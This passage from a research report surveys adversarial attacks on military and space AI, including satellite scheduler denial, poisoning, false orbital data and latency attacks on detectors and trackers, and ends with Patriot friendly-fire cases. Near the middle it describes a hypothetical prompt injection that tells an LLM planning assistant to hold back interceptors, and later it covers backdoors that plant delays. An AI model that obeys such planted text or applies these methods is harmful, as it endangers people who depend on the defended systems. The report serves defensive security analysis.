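| Runs still degraded 15 decisions after the attack | 1.2% | 12.5% |

About a quarter of the victims would have gone unserved even without the attack (first row). After correcting for this, Aviv and colleagues attribute a denial rate of 98.3% to the attack for the rule-based scheduler and 57% to 89% for the learned one.

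The simple scheduler lost more service, but the comparison was uneven. The attacker could calculate exactly how much traffic would defeat the simple scheduler, and could use as much as it needed. Against the learned scheduler, it had to search for a successful combination with a budget of 0.2 to 5 gigabits per second. Half of the successful single-decision attacks on the simple scheduler needed no more than 0.44 gigabits per second, or about 18 terminals at the assumed 25 megabits per second each. But the most demanding tenth needed at least 65.9 gigabits per second, or more than 2,600 terminals. The learned scheduler may therefore have done better partly because the attacker had a smaller budget against it.

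The attacker also had to add more and more traffic elsewhere to keep the victim cut off, because the victim's unserved data piled up and raised its priority. Over 15 decisions against the simple rule, the median attack traffic rose from under 1 to about 7.5 gigabits per second, or 300 terminals' worth.

In the simulation, the satellite discarded any data that had waited 300 milliseconds, the time taken by fifteen decisions. A command to a drone could therefore expire before its cell received a beam. The attack also worked in a 15-second test in which more traffic built up between decisions. The simple rule left the victim unserved in 96% of decisions, and the learned policy did so in up to 93.5%.

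The attacker did not need a copy of the learned scheduler. In a black-box test, Aviv and colleagues used traffic estimates that an outsider could make to design attacks on substitute schedulers they had trained separately. The victim went without a beam in about 59% of decisions, compared with 62% when the attacker used the real scheduler and the same estimates. The victim's throughput still fell by 76% to 77%.

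The rule-based scheduler recovered faster than the learned policy and was easier to protect. Reserving two of the five beams for the cells that had waited longest cut the share of decisions that left the victim unserved from 99.75% to 23.5% for the rule-based scheduler, and from 91.9% to 49.6% for the learned policy. An attacker who knew about the reserved beams might undo some of this improvement. Without such protection, a simple scheduler would be a poor backup because it relies on the same demand figures that the attacker has manipulated.

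Aviv and colleagues tested the attack only in simulation. They acknowledge that on a real network, traffic may arrive at unpredictable times, operators may limit each terminal's rate, and the scheduler may follow rules that outsiders cannot see. These obstacles would probably make the attack less reliable, but the scheduler would still respond to demand that an attacker can create.

### Why another scheduler barely changed

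Zheng and colleagues got a much more reassuring result with a different learned scheduler. They simulated a satellite with eight beams and 60 users, and altered the scheduler's estimates of signal strength by up to 10%. Even the strongest of three standard attacks hardly affected the scheduler's total reward. At low demand, each user's throughput also barely changed.

The two attacks changed different inputs. Zheng and colleagues made small changes to signal strength but left the queues of waiting data, the users' positions and the time remaining to serve them untouched, so the scheduler still had plenty of accurate information. The scheduler also picked beams by rank, so a small change in signal strength mattered only if it altered the order. Aviv and colleagues changed the queues, and by much larger amounts.

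The attackers' goals differed as well. Zheng and colleagues' attack pushed the scheduler away from its usual choice, but not specifically towards a harmful one. If several choices are almost equally good, switching between them does little harm. An attack that aimed to deprive one user of resources might have done more damage within the same 10% limit.

Zheng and colleagues also compared their scheduler with simpler ones, but only without an attack, so the results don't show which would cope best with an attacker. Their scheduler was 16.6% more energy-efficient than a rule that served the longest queues while spacing out the beams, and that is a reason to use learning. Both studies suggest that designers should ask which inputs an enemy can change, and by how much, before they compare algorithms.

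### Routing between satellites

Attackers can also exploit the information that satellites use to route data to one another. According to *What is Cybersecurity in Space?* (Mattar, Piranda and colleagues, 2025), many links between satellites still update routing information without strong authentication, so an attacker could send false updates. The paper also reports that jamming or spoofing can force detours that raise the delay from the usual 20–40 milliseconds to 200 or more. Remote control that tolerates only 100 milliseconds of delay would then fail even if every message arrived intact.

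Deceiving a router that learns from experience might affect its choices even after the attack ends. *Queue-Aware and Resilient Routing in LEO Satellite Networks Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes satellites that continue to update their routing policies from local observations after deployment. The design scores each link's reliability, partly because jamming may disable some links. An attacker who repeatedly created false congestion might train the satellites to keep avoiding a healthy link. This scenario is hypothetical, since the paper does not test such an attack.

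### A risk assessment of satellite AI

Shigol and colleagues tried to compare such risks across five uses of machine learning: choosing radio frequencies to avoid jamming, shaping beams, allocating frequencies between beams, detecting abnormal network traffic, and detecting faults from a satellite's telemetry. They took one published design for each use and scored the attacks that might apply to it. Each score combines how easily an attacker could gain access, how often similar attacks have succeeded in published research, and how much harm the attack would do.

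The researchers set weights for access according to where the model runs, the satellite's orbit and who owns it:

| Factor | Easiest to attack | In between | Hardest to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | User equipment, 1.0 | Ground systems, 0.7; payload, 0.4 | Satellite's core systems, 0.1 |
| Orbit | Low, 1.0 | Medium, 0.8 | Geostationary, 0.7 |
| Owner | Private or research, 0.8 | Commercial, 0.5 | Government, 0.2 |

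Poisoning attacks and evasion attacks (which alter inputs to cause wrong answers) were among the top risks for all five uses. One black-box poisoning attack was a top risk for four of the five, with an average score of 8.42. The corresponding evasion attack was a top risk for two and averaged 7.99. Shigol and colleagues conclude that operators need to secure the data and procedures they use for retraining.

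These scores are judgements, not measurements. The researchers call the weights heuristic, and they did not attack any satellite or run any of the five models. Poisoning stayed at the top when they varied the weights, so the ranking does not depend on one exact set of values, but the underlying assumptions could still be wrong. A score of 8.42 is not a probability and does not predict how often an attack would succeed.

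Shigol and colleagues also concluded that real-time uses are more exposed to attacks that slow the AI down. This makes sense because they have less time to spare, but the scores only partly support it. Slowdown scored 8.64 for beam shaping but 6.45 for avoiding jamming, slightly below the 6.73 for telemetry analysis, their example of work not done in real time.

The *JANUS* study exposed another weakness in this kind of assessment, which is that new experiments may quickly change how known attacks are ranked. In a table of threats published in February 2026, Shigol and colleagues rated denial of service as having low or no relevance to beam hopping. Seven months later, *JANUS*, whose team included three of the same researchers, showed in simulation that a denial-of-service attack could cut off almost any chosen area.

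### False debris

Satellite operators also have to decide when to spend fuel on avoiding a collision. They usually cannot track debris themselves, so they rely on orbital data from others, often in a compact format called a two-line element set. *Sanctuary lost* (2021) argues that an attacker could cause unnecessary manoeuvres or even collisions by altering this data on its way to an operator. Deleting a genuine warning could also lead to a collision. *EphemeriShield* (2021) describes an earlier proposal, Cyber-ASAT, to change debris records so that false alarms exhaust a satellite's fuel or interrupt its work.

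*Towards a Systematic Taxonomy of Attacks against Space Infrastructures* (2025) lists inserting false data into tracking databases as an attack. According to Chen's master's thesis, *TLE Data Deception Attacks Against Satellite Ground Stations* (2026), most ground stations do not check whether incoming orbital data is physically plausible. A station without this check could accept a sudden, unexplained shift in an object's recorded orbit, even though it should arouse suspicion.

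Shigol and colleagues call the use of fake debris to force manoeuvres speculative, which is still fair because the evidence consists of arguments and simulations, with no documented case of an attacker moving a satellite in this way. Draining a satellite's fuel would also take many false alarms. If the satellite carried enough fuel to change its speed by 50 metres per second in total, and each manoeuvre used 0.1 metres per second, the attacker would need 500. One well-timed alarm could be more useful, because a satellite that is manoeuvring may miss the picture it was meant to take.

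Researchers have proposed using reinforcement learning to plan these manoeuvres. An automatic planner could respond faster to a real danger, but it could also respond to a false one before a person had time to question the data.

### Language models as planners

Researchers have also begun to propose large language models for military allocation. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) describes a system in which a language model assigns weapons to targets as the situation changes. The paper cites swarms and deceptive tactics among the reasons allocating defences has become harder.

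Language models can wrongly treat text in their input as instructions, a weakness that ordinary optimisers do not have. Security researchers call deliberately exploiting this weakness prompt injection. If a planning assistant read intercepted messages or field reports, an enemy might plant a sentence in them telling it to hold back interceptors or ignore a certain type of aircraft. This is a hypothetical extension of attacks on civilian assistants, and its effect would depend on what text the military system accepted and whether it could act without approval.

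A conventional program could catch some of the resulting mistakes, because scoring a proposed assignment takes only a few multiplications per threat, even though finding the best one is hard. Suppose a manipulated assistant sent all four interceptors at one missile in the earlier example. The program would calculate 1.01 expected surviving missiles, compared with 0.18 for an even split, and could reject the plan. The program would not catch a planted report that caused the system to count two decoys as missiles, because its calculation would use the same false list of missiles.

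## How can an attack make the AI slow instead of wrong?

An attack that makes 20,000 false objects appear in one camera frame may delay a defender's decision until it is too late, even if the software eventually discards every one of them. Adding two decoys to the defender's list of threats may instead lead the allocator to make a worse decision. Latency attacks like the first exploit stages of the software whose workload depends on what an input contains as well as on its size, so an image of ordinary size can give one stage far more items than usual to process.

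An attack can slow an AI system by making it generate more intermediate items to process, which Gu and colleagues call intermediate-work amplification in their survey. These items can be boxes in a detector, objects in a tracker or words in a language model's answer. Ten times as many items take about ten times as long if a stage handles each item once, and can take about a hundred times as long if it compares every item with every other.

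### Phantom boxes in a detector

The neural network in a typical camera-based detector is hard to slow down, because it does the same calculations on every image of a given size. Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, tried to slow the network itself and failed. They then attacked the next stage, non-maximum suppression (NMS), in which the software removes duplicate boxes. It usually works like this:

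1. The network proposes a fixed number of candidate boxes. YOLOv5, a popular detector, proposes 25,200 for an image of 640 by 640 pixels.
2. The software discards the boxes that score below a threshold. An ordinary street scene might leave about 100.
3. It sorts the remaining boxes by score.
4. It keeps the best box, discards any others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the boxes that are left.

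If the boxes hardly overlap, the last step removes very few of them, and the software compares almost every pair. A set of n boxes contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 boxes and about 200 million for 20,000. The attacker therefore computes a faint pattern that raises the scores of thousands of empty boxes.

Shapira and colleagues designed a single pattern to add to every frame of a video. It increased an object detector's processing time by 45%, while the detector still found 77% of the real objects. In a separate video test, the frame rate fell from about 40 to 16 frames per second. Random noise of the same strength did not slow the detector.

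They also found that a stronger flood makes the attack easier to notice. One version of the pattern sent 19,200 boxes to NMS, but the detector found only 18% of the real objects. A milder version sent 13,800 boxes, and the detector found 56%. Both versions hid real objects, so in practice many latency attacks are partly integrity attacks.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, worked out which part of the flood causes the delay. For large numbers of boxes, they approximate the time NMS takes as

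time = s × (C² + B × C)

where C is the number of boxes that enter NMS, B is the number that survive it, and s depends on the hardware. B cannot be larger than C, so making every box survive can at most double the time. Doubling the number that enter roughly quadruples it. Chen and colleagues therefore stopped trying to control how the boxes overlapped and just produced as many as possible.

They measured the slowdown on a Jetson NX, a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras. A detector that normally took 16.4 milliseconds per image took about 13 times as long, or roughly 210 milliseconds. A smaller one slowed by a factor of 11, from 11.5 to roughly 130 milliseconds. Either delay would make the drone in the earlier example miss its 100-millisecond deadline before it began tracking anything. The attackers had full knowledge of the detectors and altered the images digitally.

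A powerful graphics processor reduces the delay because it can compare many pairs of boxes at once. Gu and colleagues describe an attack, Groundswell, that increased the number of boxes 188-fold, from 101 to about 19,000. On a desktop graphics card, the total processing time rose only 2.7-fold, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds.

### Doubts about NMS attacks

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit tested whether such attacks would work on equipment that people use. In *Latency NMS Attacks* (2025), they conclude that "in their current form, NMS latency attacks are just fantasy". Their evaluation method, EVADE, tested the four attacks with public code, including Phantom Sponges and Overload. According to Gu and colleagues, it used seven hardware platforms and 15 YOLO models.

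None of the four attacks transferred to another version or size of YOLO, so an attacker would need to know exactly which model the target used. Patterns meant to work on any image also failed on images from a different collection, even when both collections showed road traffic. The attacks still worked after the researchers converted the detector to another file format, as engineers often do before installing a model on a vehicle.

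EVADE timed NMS on artificial sets of boxes and compared the results with time budgets of 100 to 500 milliseconds. On a graphics processor, NMS would stay within these budgets for any number of boxes an attack could produce. On an ordinary processor, the delay depended on the detector. YOLOv5 can pass about 25,000 boxes to NMS, enough for a delay of two seconds. YOLOv8 passes at most 8,000, which kept the delay below 500 milliseconds.

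The finding on transfer is strong evidence that attacks on an unknown detector are unlikely to work, but it is less reassuring for a drone that an enemy can capture. The finding on graphics processors is weaker, partly because the team did not time every attack on every platform. It also seems to conflict with the 210 milliseconds that Chen and colleagues measured on a Jetson. Gu and colleagues say that the original studies left out settings that strongly affect the delay, such as the NMS implementation, so it is hard to tell why the results differ.

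The budgets are also long for a fast vehicle. The drone in the earlier example has only 20 milliseconds of slack, so the 26 milliseconds that Groundswell added on a desktop card would make it late, even though the delay would be harmless by EVADE's standard.

### False objects that stay in the tracker

EVADE examined only NMS, but the tracker is often easier to overload. Many detectors report at most a few hundred objects per frame, however many boxes they process. This limits how many new objects reach the tracker in each frame, but not how many it keeps from earlier frames.

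For each frame, a typical tracker predicts where every known object should now be and matches these predictions with the new boxes. If an object has no match, the tracker keeps it in memory for a while, because a lorry that passes behind a tree will probably reappear. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) exploits this memory. Its attack makes false boxes appear in one part of the image until the tracker accepts them as objects. These boxes then vanish and others appear elsewhere, but the first ones return just before the tracker would delete them.

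The false objects can therefore accumulate. Suppose a detector reports at most 300 boxes per frame and the tracker keeps a missing object for 30 frames. In the worst case, the tracker could hold about 300 × 30 = 9,000 false objects and would have to compare each with 300 new boxes, or 2.7 million pairs. With 20 real objects and 20 boxes, it would compare 400 pairs.

Ma and colleagues tested four combinations of detector and tracker on two collections of video and three graphics cards. On average, tracking became 453.8 times slower, and the whole process from image to tracked objects became 28.4 times slower. The FairMOT tracker raises the tracking average considerably because it slowed by a factor of 1,573 to 2,648 on one collection. Without those three results, the tracking average is about 210.

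The whole chain slowed less because tracking normally takes a small part of the total time. In the drone example, tracking takes 5 of the 80 milliseconds. If tracking took ten times as long, the whole chain would take 125 milliseconds, only about 1.6 times as long but enough to miss the deadline.

SlowTrack also caused longer delays than attacks aimed at NMS. With a simple tracker called SORT on one graphics card, processing a frame took 1,082 milliseconds under SlowTrack and 411 under Overload, compared with about 21 normally. When the researchers fed such delays into a driving simulator, the car crashed in 76 of 80 runs, but never without an attack. They altered the video digitally and knew the detector's weights, but did not need the tracker's details.

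Gu and colleagues cite a later measurement of a smaller slowdown on a Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful computer than the Jetson NX. The average number of objects in the tracker's memory rose from about 20 to 1,678, and tracking took 140 milliseconds instead of 3.3, or 43 times as long. A standard tracking score fell from 57 to 1, so the attack also made the output almost useless. A monitor that checked whether objects moved plausibly would probably detect a problem.

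### Detectors without NMS

Some newer detectors, including YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR, do not need NMS because they are trained to produce one box per object. They evaluate the same number of possible boxes in every frame, so extra objects cannot slow them down. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) found in *TrackFlood* that an attacker can still overload the tracker that processes their output.

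The attack adds a pattern that makes the detector report phantom objects, spread across the image because a tracker might merge phantoms that are close together. For each detector, the researchers computed a fixed pattern in advance and tested it on road scenes that they had not used to design it. They ran everything on a Jetson AGX Orin and set a deadline of 33 milliseconds, the time between frames at 30 frames per second.

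The weaker attack in the table changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, which is hard to see. The strongest changed pixels by up to 32 levels, or about 13% of the full range. A 2× slowdown means detection and tracking together took twice as long as usual.

| Detector and tracker | Weaker attack: slowdown | Weaker attack: deadlines missed | Strongest attack: slowdown | Strongest attack: deadlines missed |
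|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 with ByteTrack | 1.47× | 0% | 6.90× | 62% |
| YOLOv10 with OC-SORT | 2.11× | 0% | 13.54× | 100% |
| YOLO26 with ByteTrack | 1.18× | 0% | 3.10× | 0% |
| YOLO26 with OC-SORT | 1.37× | 0% | 5.09× | 72% |
| RT-DETR with ByteTrack | 1.09× | 0% | 1.90× | 26% |
| RT-DETR with OC-SORT | 1.11× | 0% | 2.19× | 78% |

The detectors' processing time changed by no more than 1%, so the delay came from the trackers. The strongest attack made YOLOv10 with OC-SORT miss every deadline, but YOLO26 with ByteTrack missed none. Whether a system misses deadlines depends on both the slowdown and how much spare time it had before the deadline. RT-DETR is a slower detector with less spare time, so roughly doubling the total processing time was enough to make it miss most deadlines with OC-SORT.

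One tracker, BOT-SORT, missed deadlines even under the weaker attack. When set to correct for the camera's movement, which takes 12 to 21 milliseconds however many objects there are, it missed 9% to 85% of deadlines, depending on the detector. But it also missed 6% to 70% under an even fainter attack that slowed it by only about 1%, so most of those misses probably came from its normal running time.

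The attack worked better in crowded scenes. In one test at the weaker setting, RT-DETR reported 65 objects per frame instead of 23, and tracking took 6.8 milliseconds instead of 3.1. On a sparse stretch of road, tracking with the same detector slowed by only 6%. The phantom objects included chairs, umbrellas and a dining table. Discarding irrelevant types of object before tracking would remove some of them, although an attacker could try to produce phantom vehicles instead.

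### Projected light

These attacks all altered images after the camera had captured them. Creating thousands of phantom boxes in a real scene is harder, because an attacker cannot alter the sky and a printed patch covers only a small part of the view. An earlier attempt with printed patches caused no meaningful delay.

In *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, Muller, Song and colleagues used a projector instead. Their system, DetStorm, identifies the surfaces around the target vehicle and projects a suitable pattern onto each one. They ran 34 trials, 15 of them in daytime, with a real autonomous test car. A person drove the car while its camera recorded the scene, and the researchers later replayed the recordings on five computers.

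| Computer | Normal time per frame | Average under attack | Longest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | 0.13 s | 7.17 s | 8.1 s |
| Jetson TX2 | 0.11 s | 3.2 s | 6.05 s |
| RTX 2080 Ti (the car's own) | 0.062 s | 1.79 s | 3.0 s |
| RTX 3070 | 0.035 s | 0.175 s | 0.6 s |
| RTX 3080 | 0.013 s | 0.175 s | 0.56 s |

The normal times come from a different set of driving images, so they are only a rough baseline, but the longest delays are too large for this difference to explain. The two small Jetson computers were far slower under attack than the newest graphics cards, which is a problem for drones that have to carry their computers. However, both Jetsons are old models, and the Jetson Orin Nano in the Swedish strike drone is considerably faster.

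DetStorm still requires the attacker to know the detector. A pattern designed for one size of YOLOv5 did not slow the other sizes, which agrees with EVADE's finding on transfer. In 63% of cases, the transferred pattern hid real objects instead. An attacker who guesses the wrong model may therefore cause detection errors without slowing the system.

Monteuuis and Petit co-wrote the DetStorm paper but left its attack out of EVADE. They argued that it shared the weaknesses of Phantom Sponges, but did not test that claim. DetStorm's average delays exceeded 100 milliseconds on every computer, even though NMS ran on the graphics processor. But those times include tracking, which took about as long as NMS and which EVADE did not measure.

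A second projector study supports the idea that the tracker is the better target outdoors. In *SlowPerception*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) reason that a projector can create only a limited number of phantoms at once, so an attacker gains more by letting them accumulate in the tracker. They report an average delay of 2.5 seconds across their tests.

Projectors would be hard to use on a battlefield. Daylight would make the projected image harder to see, and at night the light would draw attention. The attacker also needs suitable surfaces within range, and there may be none where a drone is flying over open ground. Projected light would barely affect a thermal camera.

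### Messages, poisoned models and flipped bits

An attacker may not need to reach the camera if vehicles share sensor data. *CP-FREEZER* (2025) describes an attack on cars that combine their laser scans to see around obstacles. A malicious participant sends altered data in an ordinary message, and the receiving car takes more than 90 times as long to process it. On a real vehicle test bed, each frame took over three seconds to process, and every attack succeeded. Military drones that share sensor data could have the same weakness, but the enemy would first have to break into the network or capture a drone with working credentials.

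Gu and colleagues also describe ways to plant a delay in the model. A backdoor can make a detector produce a huge number of boxes only when a trigger appears, so ordinary speed tests would miss it. Another attack flips chosen bits of the model in memory by rapidly reading neighbouring memory cells. Flipping 31 bits was enough to make one detector up to 20.4 times slower. Radiation also flips bits, but at random, so it is very unlikely to produce this combination.

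### From road vehicles to military and space hardware

Most research on latency attacks concerns road vehicles. Gu and colleagues' comparison of 13 attacks on cameras, laser scanners and related systems lists no test on military or space hardware. Some of the results may apply to military drones, which use similar detectors. The Swedish drone's computer belongs to the same family as the one in the TrackFlood test, but it is a smaller model and would probably have less spare processing time.

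Military scenes may be less favourable to the attacker. A drone over a snowfield detects fewer objects than a car in a city, and TrackFlood had little effect in sparse scenes. An enemy who controls the ground could fill it with real objects without knowing anything about the AI, but would need a lot of them. In the TrackFlood test, the strongest attack on YOLOv10 produced about 240 detections per frame, and the tracker with the lighter workload still met more than a third of its deadlines. A few dozen decoys in view would probably delay such a system by only a few milliseconds, although they could still mislead it.

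Missile defences and satellites have more time, but their slack can be just as small a share of it. The illustrative missile interception had ten seconds of slack in a chain of 160 seconds. A three-second delay in one frame would not matter there, but the same delay in every frame could prevent the system from building a track.

### Draining the power supply

Some attacks mainly increase energy use. When a neural network processes an image, many of the numbers inside it are zero, and some specialised chips save power by skipping them. Shumailov and colleagues used the term "sponge examples" for inputs that remove such savings or otherwise create extra work. According to Gu and colleagues, sponge examples often increased the energy use and response time of language models by a factor of about 30. The effect on image classifiers was much weaker. A later study measured an increase of at most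 about 3% and could not reproduce the original results. Ordinary graphics processors generally do not skip individual zeros, so an attacker gains little by targeting them this way.

Poisoning can have a larger effect on vision models. In one simulation of a specialised chip, an attacker who controlled 5% to 15% of the training updates raised energy use by up to 57%, while accuracy stayed within three percentage points of normal. The increase affected every image and required no trigger.

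For a small drone, even that might not matter much. If the motors use 150 watts and the computer uses 10, a 57% increase in the computer's power use raises the total by 3.6%, which would shorten a 30-minute flight by about a minute. A satellite has no motors to keep it in the air, so computing can take a larger share of its power. If it had enough energy to run an AI model for ten minutes per orbit, the same increase would cut that to just over six. The extra heat could force the model to stop even sooner.

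Early-exit networks are another target. They save time and energy on easy images by stopping once an intermediate layer's confidence in its answer is high enough. An attacker can alter an image to keep that confidence low, so that the network runs to the end. An attack called DeepSloth removed 90% to 100% of the benefit of stopping early, but in white-box tests it also reduced accuracy by 75% to 99%, so it would be easy to notice.

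The delay from such an attack is limited, because at worst the network runs all its layers. A system designed with enough time for the full network will still meet its deadline, though it may use more battery power. This limit no longer applies if the later layers run on another computer. In one DeepSloth test, a small device handled easy images itself and sent the rest to a remote server. Under attack, it sent at least 96% of all images, and the average response time on one set of images rose from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds. A satellite that relied on a ground station for difficult images might have to wait until its next pass over the station.

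### Runaway reasoning

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and determines when to stop. Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. An attacker can exploit this with a question that makes the model write a very long chain of steps. Gu and colleagues cite a case in which one harmless-looking prompt triggered tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

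The time a model takes to respond grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens it generates. At 100 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes five seconds, but 20,000 tokens take 200 seconds, longer than the 170-second boost phase of a solid-fuel missile.

Gu and colleagues list documents that a system retrieves, and descriptions of the software tools it can use, as other ways to deliver such attacks, so the attacker does not always need to type the question. An enemy who planted text in a military planning assistant's source material could therefore delay its plans as well as distort them. The operators could limit the number of tokens, but if the model reached the limit while still reasoning, they would have no plan when the time ran out.

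## When does a wrong or late answer become a failed mission?

Researchers usually report how much an attack slows one stage of an AI system, or how often it fools one model. A modest slowdown in a long stage can make a mission fail when a huge slowdown in a short stage would not. Gu and colleagues derive a simple rule for when a slowdown causes a missed deadline.

### How much slowdown a deadline allows

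Suppose a system runs its stages one after another and normally takes a total time T. One stage takes a share f of that time, or fT, and the others take (1 − f)T. If an attack makes that stage A times slower and leaves the others alone, the new total is

(1 − f)T + A × fT = T × [1 + f(A − 1)]

The system misses its deadline D only if this total exceeds D, which means that

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

For example, suppose the whole chain takes 20 milliseconds, the tracker takes a tenth of that, and the deadline is 33 milliseconds. The other stages take 18 milliseconds, so the tracker can take up to 15 milliseconds instead of its usual 2 before the chain misses the deadline. The attacker therefore has to slow the tracker by a factor of more than 1 + (33/20 − 1)/0.1 = 7.5.

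| Normal total time | Share taken by the attacked stage | Slowdown needed to miss a 33 ms deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 5% | More than 14× |
| 20 ms | 10% | More than 7.5× |
| 20 ms | 50% | More than 2.3× |
| 30 ms | 10% | More than 2× |

The system in the last row has only 3 milliseconds of slack, so even a short stage is a useful target for an attacker. A longer deadline doesn't help if the normal work fills most of it. The illustrative missile interception took 160 seconds against a deadline of 170, and the decision stage accounted for 30 of those 160 seconds. An attack that made the decision take a third longer would use up the remaining 10 seconds.

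The rule assumes that the stages run in sequence. If two stages run at the same time, slowing the shorter one causes no delay until it takes longer than the other. The share f can also change during an attack, because some systems send different inputs through different models. Gu and colleagues cite AESOP, an attack that increased such a system's computation 2,407-fold by choosing which path to overload. Attacking only the most vulnerable model increased it 117-fold.

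### Ceilings, queues and shared computers

Some stages limit how much an attack can slow them. A detector proposes a fixed number of boxes, and a language model stops at its token limit. If the slowdown at that limit is below the threshold, no attack on that stage alone can cause a missed deadline. But many limits are far above normal output. The NMTSloth study found that 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models allowed outputs of 500 to 600 tokens. A model that usually writes 25 tokens could run 20 times as long before reaching a 500-token limit.

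A timeout ends the delay but discards the unfinished work, so the system loses data. When researchers tried to protect a pipeline from AESOP with batching, limited buffers and confidence thresholds, the pipeline either processed far less data than normal or discarded 96.7% of its data. At that loss rate, a drone camera recording 30 frames per second would deliver about one frame per second.

Small delays can also build up. Suppose frames arrive every 33 milliseconds, an attack makes each take 40 milliseconds to process, and the software queues frames instead of dropping old ones. Each frame adds 7 milliseconds to the lag, so after 300 frames, or about ten seconds, the system is 2.1 seconds behind. If clean frames take 20 milliseconds, the system takes about five seconds to catch up after the attack ends. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the backlog, the number of consecutive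 missed deadlines and the recovery time, which a single slowdown figure does not measure.

If several programs share a computer, an attack on one can delay the others. In the simplest model of a queue, the average response time is the processing time divided by the share of capacity that is free. The average response therefore takes twice the processing time when the computer is 50% busy and ten times the processing time when it is 90% busy. An attack called GateDrain, which makes small devices send more work to a shared server, raised demand by a factor of 2.16. When the server was near full capacity, this raised the 99th-percentile delay for ordinary requests by a factor of 2.26 to 12.8. A drone that ran its detector and its flight controller on the same processor might have a similar problem unless the software reserved time for the controller.

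The result also depends on how the system responds to a late answer. In the SlowTrack simulations, the attacked car might have avoided many crashes by stopping whenever its perception fell behind, but the attacker could then have stopped it at will. An interceptor in flight cannot stop and wait, so it needs another fallback.

### Delay as distance

A vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second moves 37.5 metres in 2.5 seconds, the average delay that the SlowPerception projector attack caused. Suppose an obstacle is 50 metres ahead and the vehicle can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 22.5 metres to stop, so it would normally stop well short of the obstacle. After a 2.5-second delay, it has only 12.5 metres left and hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second.

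A satellite in a 500-kilometre orbit passes over the ground at about 7 kilometres per second, so its view moves about 70 kilometres in 10 seconds. If each picture covers a strip 50 kilometres long, a picture taken 10 seconds late shows entirely different ground.

The satellite cannot turn round for another try. When it completes its next orbit about 94 minutes later, it crosses the equator roughly 2,600 kilometres farther west because the Earth has rotated. A camera that can tilt 30 degrees sees less than 300 kilometres to either side, so a missed target near the equator may be out of reach for many orbits. Another satellite could take the picture sooner if the operator has one in a suitable place.

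A delay matters less for radio contact because a ground station can communicate with the satellite from up to about 2,400 kilometres away. A 10-second delay early in an 11-minute contact uses only 1.5% of it. In the last few seconds, the same delay could cause a warning to miss the contact, and at some stations the next one is several orbits later.

### How errors fade or spread

Later stages of a system can filter out some wrong answers. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) studied how a detector's errors affect a self-driving car's tracker. The tracker ignored a new object until the detector had found it in several consecutive frames. At 30 frames per second, the recommended settings were to start a track after 6 frames with a detection and delete it after 60 frames, or two seconds, without one.

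An attacker therefore has to fool the detector 60 times in a row to erase an object that the tracker already follows. Jia and colleagues concluded that this requires a success rate of over 98%, which no attack had achieved at the time. The best one they cite reached 72% on real roads. If each frame is an independent trial, a 98% success rate gives a 30% chance of 60 successes in a row (0.98^60), and a 90% rate gives about a 0.2% chance. As in RAND's video calculation, similarity between successive frames would improve the attacker's odds.

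The tracker offers much less protection if a drone first sees a vehicle with the patch already on it. If the patch hides the vehicle in a random half of the frames, the tracker takes an average of 126 frames, or 4.2 seconds, to get the six detections in a row it needs to start a track. Without the patch, it would take 0.2 seconds. A more lenient rule would start the track sooner but also produce more false tracks.

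Jia and colleagues also exploited the tracker's error correction by moving an object's box slightly to one side instead of only hiding it. The tracker calculated a false velocity from the shift and predicted that the object would keep moving that way. When the true box returned, it was too far from the prediction for the tracker to match the two. The false track could then last two seconds, and the real object could be missing for 0.2 seconds. On 20 recorded driving clips, attacking three frames succeeded almost every time, while attacks aimed only at the detector succeeded at most 25% of the time.

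Designers cannot solve this just by changing how long the tracker keeps objects in memory. With a memory of 5 frames instead of 60, an attack that has a 90% chance of working in each frame, independent of the others, has a 59% chance of erasing an object. A longer memory prolongs false tracks and gives latency attacks such as SlowTrack more time to accumulate them.

Errors spread more easily when the next stage has no independent evidence to check them against, as when an allocator receives a list of threats that includes decoys. A person may be able to check the list against other information, but also has a deadline.

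### Crews who trusted the system

Late on 22 March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing its two crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The computer's criteria covered missiles from around the world and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. The Tornado's "identification friend or foe" system, which answers coded radio challenges, had a fault that the crew did not know about.

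The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been better in this case, but dangerous if the track had been a real missile.

In a second Patriot shootdown in the same war, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. Commanders had earlier switched their launchers to standby so that they could take a second look before firing. According to the army psychologist John Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, an officer then ordered the launchers back to ready, intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so one of them fired, and the interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. The officer either did not know about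 the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units engaged 11 targets in that war, two of which were friendly aircraft. Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training did not include these warnings. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, still rated Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their areas, and the board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

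The board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war. With so many friendly flights and so few enemy missiles, even a very accurate classifier can produce a worrying share of false targets. A classifier that mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile would produce about four false targets alongside the nine real ones.

Neither shootdown involved an attack on the software, and the Tornado inquiry describes programmed criteria, not a trained neural network. The shootdowns are evidence of how people respond to a convincing false target when they have a minute to decide. Crews would face the same time limit if an attacker could create such targets on purpose.

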